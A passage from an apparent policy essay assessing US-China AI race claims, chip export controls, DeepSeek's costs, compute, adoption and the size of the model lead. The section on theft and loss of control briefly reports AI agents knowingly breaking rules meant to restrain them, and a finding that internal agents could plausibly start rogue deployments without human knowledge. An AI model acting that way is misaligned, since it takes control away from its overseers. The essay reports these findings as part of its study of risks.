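That reply raises the question of how to tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. This was political scientist Daniel Drezner's first objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). He wrote that without a way to identify such technologies beforehand, the theory explains the past but is of limited use for the present. In 1983, Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought knowledge engineering was a general-purpose technology.

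Ding answered that researchers have begun to measure generality early. One method counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. A word that appears in patents for engines, medicines and farm machinery suggests wider use than one confined to telephones. This is better than guessing, but patents record what inventors hope to do, so they could mislead in the same way as qubit counts.

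The forty-year delay is harder to deal with. Politicians rarely plan that far ahead, as Drezner pointed out. It also makes the theory difficult to disprove. If a country adopts a technology quickly and sees no gain in ten years, which is roughly where American 5G stands, Ding could say that the technology was never general-purpose or that the gain is still to come. The theory would be easier to test if he gave a date by which each technology's gain should appear.

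David Kang, who studies East Asia, offered a simpler explanation for Japan. Its population was too small and its governments avoided economic reform, so its economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. He put Japan's population at about a third of America's. Ding corrected this to about half, and added that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. Those two percentages must have been calculated differently, because a country with half the people and 85 per cent of the output per person would have an economy about 43 per cent as large. Probably one of them adjusts for price differences and the other does not. Either way, Japan was a serious challenger, but Kang's point about population still holds, because with half as many people Japan needed twice the American output per person to match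 America's total output.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked which kinds of training system spread a technology well, since Ding tends to infer a good system from a good result. Ding conceded that he does not specify this and suggested that decentralised systems may do better. His work also shares some of the limits of the feature table, because he studied three industrial revolutions whose outcomes he knew. His statistical comparison of computer use in a wider group of countries partly makes up for this.

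The most practical objection concerns national defence. Atkinson told Ding that a country could have superb productivity in insurance and rubbish collection and still lose a war if it could not make drones and missiles. Ding agreed that governments should keep funding advanced research, then described his work with Allan Dafoe on electricity. In the late 19th century, people expected electric "rays of destruction" that would sweep battlefields. Electricity instead gave armies better communications, transport and coastal defences, spread across many units.

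The atomic bomb is the obvious exception, because it was a single weapon and it mattered who built it first. Ding's argument is about economic leadership over decades and does not rule out such weapons, so it offers little help to a government that fears one. That government has to assess the particular weapon, including how long a lead would last.

Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argue that even a short lead can matter when a race has no finish line. Their model is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could always build another battleship. If one country falls behind for a while, its rival may attack before the chance disappears. This is a sound reason to care about relative strength at every moment, and a delay of forty years does not refute it. But strength has to be measured correctly, and the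 admirals left out competing technologies. ChinaTalk's editor added a note that navies before 1914 had invested too little in submarines, and that many people were shocked in the Second World War by how much aircraft carriers mattered compared with battleships.

### Can a wrong claim still pay for useful work?

Defenders of failed programmes often argue that the money did some good. The Fifth Generation trained a cohort of Japanese computer scientists, and Concorde may have helped French engineers build the first Airbus. Some forecasters also question whether accuracy is the right standard for a forecast. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) treats accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary for a successful forecast. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, argues that a forecast's value depends on how much it improves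 decisions, and that the best forecasts often fail to come true because someone acted to prevent the predicted outcome.

Vanston's point matters for scoring alarms, since a warning that worked would look false afterwards. But this explanation applies only if someone took an action that could have changed the result. The Soviet leaders chose a small missile force in about 1958, when Washington was still ordering further reports on the Gaither panel's proposals. The supersonic case is clearer, because Congress refused to act on the warning and the disaster Senator Goldwater predicted still never came.

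Useful by-products count in a project's favor only if they are worth more than what the same money could have bought directly. Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about $327 million over eleven years and employed around 100 engineers at its height. That is at most 1,100 engineer-years of work, at about $300,000 each, including the cost of the special machines. If the lasting benefit was training, the government could have trained many more people by paying for their doctorates instead of building hardware.

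A race claim can also make the work worse. Officials who believe that a rival is about to win tend to commit early to a design and a date, as they did with the supersonic airliner and the Fifth Generation. Alarm about a rival brings money to bad projects as well as good ones, and there is no evidence in these cases that good projects are more likely to get it.

The defence is stronger where the alarmists had asked for the work that proved useful. Medin and Louie were probably wrong about what America would lose by coming second in 5G, but they were right that its phone companies needed mid-band spectrum. Their advice rested on how far radio waves travel, so it would have been just as good if China had built no network. Halaby's case for hurrying, by contrast, depended on Concorde. Anyone weighing a proposal that comes with a race claim can ask whether the project would be worth its cost without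 the rival. If it would not, the case for it depends entirely on whether the rival is really racing and whether coming second would do harm.

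## Claims about the AI race from 2017 to 2025, checked against results

The feature table includes no claims about AI, so those claims can be used to test it. Politicians and companies have talked of an AI race since 2017, and part of the result is already clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score for each model. By that score, American developers have built every *frontier model* (the most capable at its date) since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Most of the figures people used in 2017 to compare the two countries were little help in predicting this.

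### China's plan and the American reaction

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an AI development plan. The goals were for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan's opening paragraph lists "first-mover advantage" as an aim (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

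Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, called it "not a moonshot" in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* and compared it to a child's list for Santa, with little on how to reach its goals. They thought it was aimed mostly at problems inside China, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. They also thought it was partly a bid for influence by the science ministry, which was losing power and had tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. One of them, Elsa Kania, took the military side more seriously and thought China might overtake the United States.

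Americans with a commercial interest in AI were more alarmed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects their claims. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned him after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook used China as an argument against restrictions. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended increasing that budget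 fivefold.

Transformer's article discloses that the publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that influenced American chip policy. The article argues that the race is overstated, but most of the statements it quotes are on the public record.

### What people counted from 2017 to 2021

| Measure | Who used it, and when | Who was ahead on it | As a guide to who built the leading models after 2022 |
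|---|---|---|---|
| Data | State Council, July 2017: "massive data resources" | China | Wrong |
| Papers | State Council, July 2017: China second in the world | China second in 2017, later first | Right in 2017, misleading once China led |
| Patents | State Council, July 2017: China second in the world | China second in 2017, later first | Right in 2017, misleading once China led |
| Government spending | Altman, 2017: "AGI Manhattan Project" | China, supposedly | Wrong |
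| Facial recognition | Zuckerberg, April 2018: "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | China | Wrong |

Forecasters most often expected data to decide the race. The Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose fund owned stakes in Chinese AI companies, made the fullest case for this in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that the great discovery, deep learning, had already been made, so the advantage would pass from the countries with the best researchers to those with the most data and the hungriest entrepreneurs. He called China the Saudi Arabia of data. China's data consisted largely of payments, clicks and faces, which are useful for recommending products and recognising people. But language models learn mainly from text, and far more of the public web is in English than in Chinese. Creemers and colleagues had already warned that much data has value only within one language, culture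 or place.

Paper and patent counts were better guides, at least at first. China ranked second on both in 2017, and Chinese developers have since come second to the United States in models. China's counts then rose, but its models stayed second. Researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and in 2023 China received about 70 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide. Yet Stanford's latest annual survey lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones (Caixin Global, 2026). Counting only high-impact patents gives a better guide, since the United States still leads in those, according to the same survey (Business Today, 2026).

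Nobody has found evidence of the Manhattan Project that Altman described. In December 2019, researchers at Georgetown University estimated China's public spending on AI research in 2018 at between $2 billion and $8.4 billion, and ruled out claims of tens of billions a year. Private money mattered far more. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, raised about $2 billion before and during its stock market listing.

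The State Council was right that Chinese companies were among the best in the world at facial recognition. But a system trained to match faces does not learn to write or program, and the companies that led in facial recognition did not go on to build China's best language models.

### What mattered instead

In June 2017, a month before China's plan, a group of mostly Google researchers published the *transformer*, a new design for neural networks. Earlier networks for language processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, so thousands of chips can share the work. It can also learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, without people to label examples. Large stocks of labelled data and low-paid workers to label it therefore mattered much less than Lee had expected.

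The next step was to make the networks bigger. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as training uses more computing power. Loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so using ten times as much lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. This gain is small but predictable, so a company could estimate the loss from a very large training run before paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used 24 times as many for Grok 4 in 2025.

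Few organisations could pay for this. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier companies, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. None of the three American companies began as a government project.

Compute is only a rough guide to how well a single model performs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as many calculations for Grok 3 as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3. Yet in the versions the two companies offered in spring 2025, Grok 3 scored only 2.2 points higher. On the same scale, GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5. Compute is a much better guide when comparing whole countries. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States had about seven times China's computing capacity.

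People underrated compute partly because they had no reason to count it. In 2017 a good research group could train a leading image-recognition system on a few graphics cards, and anyone in Beijing or Boston could buy the same cards. National totals for papers and patents were already available. Access to chips began to differ between countries only when training runs became very expensive and the American government began to restrict sales.

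### Who saw it coming

Several early analysts were partly right. Creemers and colleagues wrote in August 2017 that government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead Chinese AI, because private companies had the data and could pay for talent, and that chips were China's weak point. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) added that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. In late 2017, the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. Of the four Chinese developers whose models attracted most attention in 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba), only Alibaba was on that list.

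Jeffrey Ding came closest to judging the overall balance between the United States and China correctly. In a March 2018 report, he scored both countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored about half as high as the United States overall and led only in data.

The best evidence for scaling came from inside the industry. In December 2017, researchers at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu showed that errors in translation, speech and image recognition fall predictably as networks learn from more data. In 2018, OpenAI published figures showing that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. OpenAI was therefore right about what would matter, although its chief was wrong about what China was doing. By the test of dissent, parts of the right answer, including Baidu's finding, were available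 by 2018, and almost all of it was available by 2020.

### The chip controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Several of the officials behind the rules had worked at the Georgetown centre or for Schmidt's commission. A few weeks before the rules, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote that the government was strangling parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Sceptics expected that China would instead learn to make its own chips sooner. Nvidia, which lost sales, later called the controls "misguided".

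The first version of the US export controls limited chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed as its best chip but a slower connection. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. They also built V3 from many specialised parts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word.

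If the controls worked as Sullivan hoped, the gap between American and Chinese models should have stayed wide or grown. The main estimates of that gap follow.

| Date | Source | Chinese lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Combined score on many tests |
| December 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | About 7½ months | DeepSeek-V3.2 against OpenAI's o4-mini |
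| March 2026 | Stanford survey | 2.7 per cent | Best model from each country |
| April 2026 | US government | About 8 months | 16 tests, some of them secret |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | About 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
| July 2026 | Calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores | At least 2½ months | Moonshot's Kimi K3 against GPT-5.5 |
| November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | 6 to 9 months | Wang's judgement |

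The estimates disagree partly because a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an American one, so the analyst has to choose what to compare it with. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: the American model just below, the one just above, or a smooth line through all of them. A hypothetical Chinese model released on 1 February 2026 with a score of 152 would have been nearly four months behind GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3, but only two and a half behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. Errors in the scores matter even more. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with a range from 141 to 147.2. Its lag would be under five months at the top of that range and at least ten at the bottom.

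The choice of test matters most. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The odds that a model solves a task depend only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and every 200 points of ability triple the odds. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 12 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

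The two models scored nearly the same on published mathematics contests, with 96 and 99 per cent on one of them. On a secret test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests deserve more weight. The testing centre works for a government that wants to stay ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

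Other results from 2026 varied widely with the task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked Moonshot's model level with GPT-5.5 overall and second in the world at office work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well it could turn software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Overall rankings also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

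Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June. A 6 per cent gap might take a month or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising. Estimates in months that have a stated method and use secret tests have stayed at about seven or eight months. Graylin says the gap has fallen from 12–14 months to two or three, but gives no method.

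A steady lag fits neither prediction. The controls did not kill China's AI industry or obviously widen the gap, and China did not catch up. We can't tell from these figures what the controls achieved, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the controls began, and we can't observe how China would have done without them. Chinese companies could also keep using chips they had already bought, which would have delayed any effect. The best evidence that the controls hurt is a 2024 remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

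Copying could also produce a steady lag. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, but it cannot take the copier far past the original. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*). If the accusation is right, part of China's progress depends on access to American models, and that access is now shrinking. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce Department rule and tighter restrictions by American developers in November 2026.

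### DeepSeek and the third Sputnik moment

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone could download and run its trained parameters. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and within days the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate and spoke of a "wake-up call". On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that China's state news agency celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

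Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's statement in December 2024 that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million. That was the price of renting 2,048 H800 chips for two months, or 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. That works out at about 340 trillion per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's top speed at standard precision, which is a normal rate for a large training run. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

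The $5.6 million was the cost of one training run, not of building DeepSeek. The company had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and chip purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with American companies' whole budgets, but a fairer comparison is with another single training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous June, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei had reason to play DeepSeek down because he wanted tighter chip controls, but Epoch AI's estimates support his account. They put V3's compute at about an eighth of Claude's, not a hundredth, though the Claude estimate is rough. Costs were falling quickly for everyone, so a cheaper model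 half a year later was not very surprising.

People drew three conclusions from DeepSeek's R1. The first was that America had lost its lead, but OpenAI had released a preview of its own first reasoning model four months earlier, and by December 2025 DeepSeek's newest model was again more than seven months behind. The second was that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's shares recovered, in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up on building more data centres. The third was that the chip controls had failed, which the steady lag neither proves nor refutes.

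Politicians used R1 to support opposite policies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it justified cancelling President Biden's safety rules, while a committee of the House of Representatives took DeepSeek's chips as evidence that restricted chips were getting past the controls. According to Graylin, neither government had known much about DeepSeek's methods beforehand. However, DeepSeek had published its method and its cost a month before the crash.

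### Testing the feature table on AI

The table below applies the same seven definitions as before to three claims about the AI race. Here, a claim is sound if it was right about who would build the leading models.

| Claim | Outcome | Feat measured | Paid forecaster | Borrowed success | Missing rival path | Missing objectors | Unheeded dissent | Rival's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
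| China will lead through data and state money, 2017–18 | False so far | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute will decide who leads, 2022–24 | Sound so far | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek ends the American lead, 2025 | False so far | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, Lee's argument counts as borrowed success because he reasoned from China's success with phone payments and apps. Critics had already written about the harm facial recognition does to people who never agreed to it, but Zuckerberg argued only from the downsides of restricting it. The fourth mark is "no" because the definition requires a rival technology that was already known. The transformer was introduced a month before China published its plan, and nobody had yet built a large language model with it.

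Both false claims relied on the rival's word, and the sound one did not. Across all ten settled or nearly settled claims, including the older cases, four of the seven false ones relied on it and none of the three sound ones did. Chance alone would produce that split one time in six, so the evidence is still thin. The fault in DeepSeek's case was also not the one this feature suggests, because DeepSeek's number was accurate and its readers misunderstood it.

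The missing rival path had looked like the most useful feature. It picked out the supersonic airliner, the Fifth Generation and 5G among the older cases, but it missed both false claims about the AI race. It only works when a forecaster overlooks a technology that already exists, and the technology that mattered barely existed in 2017.

The first column was wrong in the opposite direction about training compute. Compute is a feat by the table's definition, since a company can use more of it without winning a single customer, so a reader in 2020 who distrusted every such measure would have rejected the best one available. Aircraft speed and inferences per second were poor measures because what buyers wanted did not depend on them. Compute was a good one because OpenAI's experiments had already tied it to model performance. The original definition left out a useful check, which is whether anyone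 has measured the link between the feat and the product.

Judging these rows in hindsight has the same weakness as judging the older ones, and 2026 is early to call any of the three outcomes final. China gave itself until 2030. Graylin reports that Chinese companies' video generators beat the best American ones in independent tests, which meets one of the goals for 2025.

The seven features also leave out whether the rival has the same goal. According to Transformer, many people around President Biden came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance and that China was racing for it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but China's main AI programme does not mention it and is about using AI in industry and public services. The government also has not gathered the country's scarce chips in one place, as a crash programme would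 require. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy it. That rule fits a government that wants its own chip industry better than one that thinks the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

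## Forecasting which variables of AI competition will matter

American officials still describe AI as a race that one country will win, but they differ on what winning means. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) promised that victory would bring "a new era of human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several similar claims and rejects them. Others appear in Transformer and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The most detailed is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes one future in which American models lead by 12 to 24 months and another in which Chinese models are almost as good.

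| Speaker | What winning brings, or losing costs | How to tell who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2025 | Power to set world standards, with economic and military benefits | Size of a country's "AI ecosystem" |
| Vice President JD Vance | Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI if the country pauses for safety | Not stated |
| Senator Chuck Schumer | Falling behind in the economy, the military, science and education | Not stated |
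| Pete Hegseth, Secretary of Defense | Military advantage | Speed |
| David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser | A world that runs on American technology | Whose technology other countries use |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies set the rules; if they fail, automated repression spreads | Months between the best models |
| President Trump, September 2026 | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Not stated |

Even one official's statements about the American lead in AI can be hard to reconcile. According to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, the Treasury secretary put the lead at only three to six months. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* quotes him telling reporters in late May 2026 that China was "trailing substantially". The statements can both be true if six months is a long time in AI, but Bessent did not say whether it is.

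The five assertions of a race claim don't hold equally well for AI. Chinese companies are competing to build leading models, but their government may have a different goal. In April testimony to a House committee about Chinese copying of American AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, but that spending would make sense whether or not Beijing is aiming for AGI.

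Whether the goal is reachable depends on what it is. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, yet it expects "transformative" AI by 2028. In January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Jeffrey Ding, who developed the diffusion theory, makes fun of the moving date in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. But a shift of a year or so is a small error for this kind of forecast, and AI has improved very quickly since January 2025.

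The table lists conflicting measures of the race, and several speakers don't give one. The prize is probably large, since people in nearly every industry can use AI. Most of the disagreement about AI competition is about whether the prize goes to whoever is first.

### Models, chips and electricity

A lead in frontier models matters if it gives one country a dangerous or valuable ability before the other can respond. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that a Chinese rule on reporting software flaws might give the government early access,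 but finds the rule ambiguous. He adds that the Firefox work showed that many of the browser maker's systems were fairly well protected.

Estimates with a stated method have put the American lead at about seven or eight months. By the definitions in the feature table, a test score is a feat, because it can rise while nobody uses the model. Cheaper models a few months behind are a rival path for many buyers, who also care about cost, speed and reliability. The main advocate, Anthropic, sells frontier models. A forecast of the lead in months is therefore of little use until someone says which ability the leader has that the follower lacks.

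The case for compute is stronger, because companies need chips to train models, run the experiments that improve them and serve customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that chips could even replace population as a source of national power, because a country with enough of them could run AI agents in place of workers. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison overstates America's lead over China, since Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Dan Wang's estimate that America has seven times China's total computing capacity is a better guide.

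Amassing compute is a feat too, but compute has a measured link to model performance. Companies on both sides of the debate over chip export controls have a financial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer. Tarun Chhabra, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that chip access was the most important factor within American control (Chhabra 2025). Ding disagrees about timing, arguing that if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and export controls may speed that up.

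AI chips need electricity, and China generates far more of it than the United States. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) reports that China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India together. Demand grew that year by about 600 terawatt-hours in China and 130 in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, which would use about 2,200 terawatt-hours a year at full power. At 2024 rates, demand would grow by that much in under four years in China and in about 17 years in the United States.

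Whichever is scarcer, chips or electricity, limits how much AI a country can run. China is short of chips, so another power station would add little to its AI capacity for now. In the United States, power may be scarcer, and the White House plan says that energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. Companies that want faster building permits stress the same point, though they stand to gain from it. The number of months a finished American data centre waits for a grid connection is therefore more useful to forecast than national electricity output.

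### Adoption and open-weight models

In Ding's theory, adoption is the most important variable. The White House plan partly supports this, stating that growth and jobs come from the uses of a technology. Surveys do not show conclusively who is ahead. The figures below come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
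| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People using AI regularly for work | 25% (Greater China) | 15% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Supporters of the adoption view also disagree about who is ahead. Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead. They cite automated ports, DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals, and a poll in which 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. They also cite Ding's book, but Ding himself believes that China has a "diffusion deficit", and notes that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. China has five times as many factory robots as the United States, but many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI.

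Adoption could outweigh a model lead, as a calculation with two invented numbers shows. Suppose the newest AI makes its users 10 per cent more productive and a model six months older makes them 8 per cent more productive. If 26.3 per cent of people use AI, Microsoft's figure for the United States, the newest model raises total output by about 2.6 per cent and the older one by 2.1 per cent. If 15.4 per cent do, as in China, the newest model raises it by only 1.5 per cent. Being six months behind reduces the gain by half a percentage point, and the lower adoption reduces it by more than one. If the older model raised productivity by only 3 per cent, the model lead would matter more than adoption.

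Adoption is a better variable to forecast than speed or qubit records because it measures what people do with a technology. But a survey that counts anyone who has tried a chatbot is nearly as uninformative as those records. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report in which 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit. It is more useful to forecast output per hour in industries that adopted AI early, compared with similar industries that did not.

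The spread of open-weight models could matter because countries that build on Chinese models may come to depend on China. American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, and the search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says that large businesses still use open-weight models less than closed ones, and that Chinese developers now keep some of their best models to themselves. Nobody has a good estimate of total use, and download counts, however impressive, would not show how much countries depend on these models.

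Anthropic compares the danger to Huawei's "good enough" network equipment. The comparison is an example of borrowed success. It leaves out that Huawei often maintains the networks it sells, while a company that has downloaded a model can run it without the developer and replace it later at modest cost. A model could still carry hidden flaws or political bias, so its developer may have real influence, but probably less than a supplier has over a phone network.

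### Theft and loss of control

How long a lead lasts depends on security against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the trained parameters, gets the whole model at once. Distillation, which trains another model on the first one's outputs, copies part of its ability more slowly. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it blamed on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which one busy customer might produce. Arbel and Tokson also mention at least one known theft of data from a major AI company and suspect that others went unnoticed.

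Companies gain commercially from rules against distillation, because the rules would also hinder competitors. Ding doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims of pirating books, is the right company to complain. That objection concerns only Anthropic's standing, and the accounts may still be real. The feature table helps little here because the important evidence is hidden, which is also why it failed on missiles. Outsiders don't know how good current security is, and a successful thief has good reason to keep them from finding out.

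Loss of control differs from the other variables because an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend could harm both the leading country and the one behind. Rendall and colleagues point to tests and incidents in 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to restrain them. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be far short of a catastrophe, but the finding concerns existing systems.

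Race claims often describe the prize without mentioning this harm, which matches the "missing objectors" column of the feature table. Hegseth went further and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI and people. Even so, American and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

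### Could a short lead become decisive?

AI may differ from the older technologies in that it can help build its successor. Concorde did nothing to speed up the design of the next airliner. If AI takes over a growing share of AI research, the country with the best models may also improve its models fastest. Anthropic argues that compute contributes too, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which get more out of each chip.

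Even a constant lag becomes more important as progress speeds up. Suppose some useful ability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's ability is then 2 to the power *L*/*D* times the follower's. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of a year, the leader is 1.6 times as capable. If the lag stays at eight months but the doubling time falls to four months, the ratio is 4, and if it falls to one month, the ratio is 256.

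Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. In November, METR reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

AI has also become better at choosing experiments, a skill people had hoped would stay human for longer. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human researchers the same eight AI research problems and computing budgets. A fixed coding agent ran the models' experiments, so the test isolated the skill of deciding what to try. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts' baseline. The models' efficiency with computing power had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the problems were easy to score and small enough for a single chip, and most of the gains came from tuning instead of new ideas. The models also didn't have to choose which problems to work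 on.

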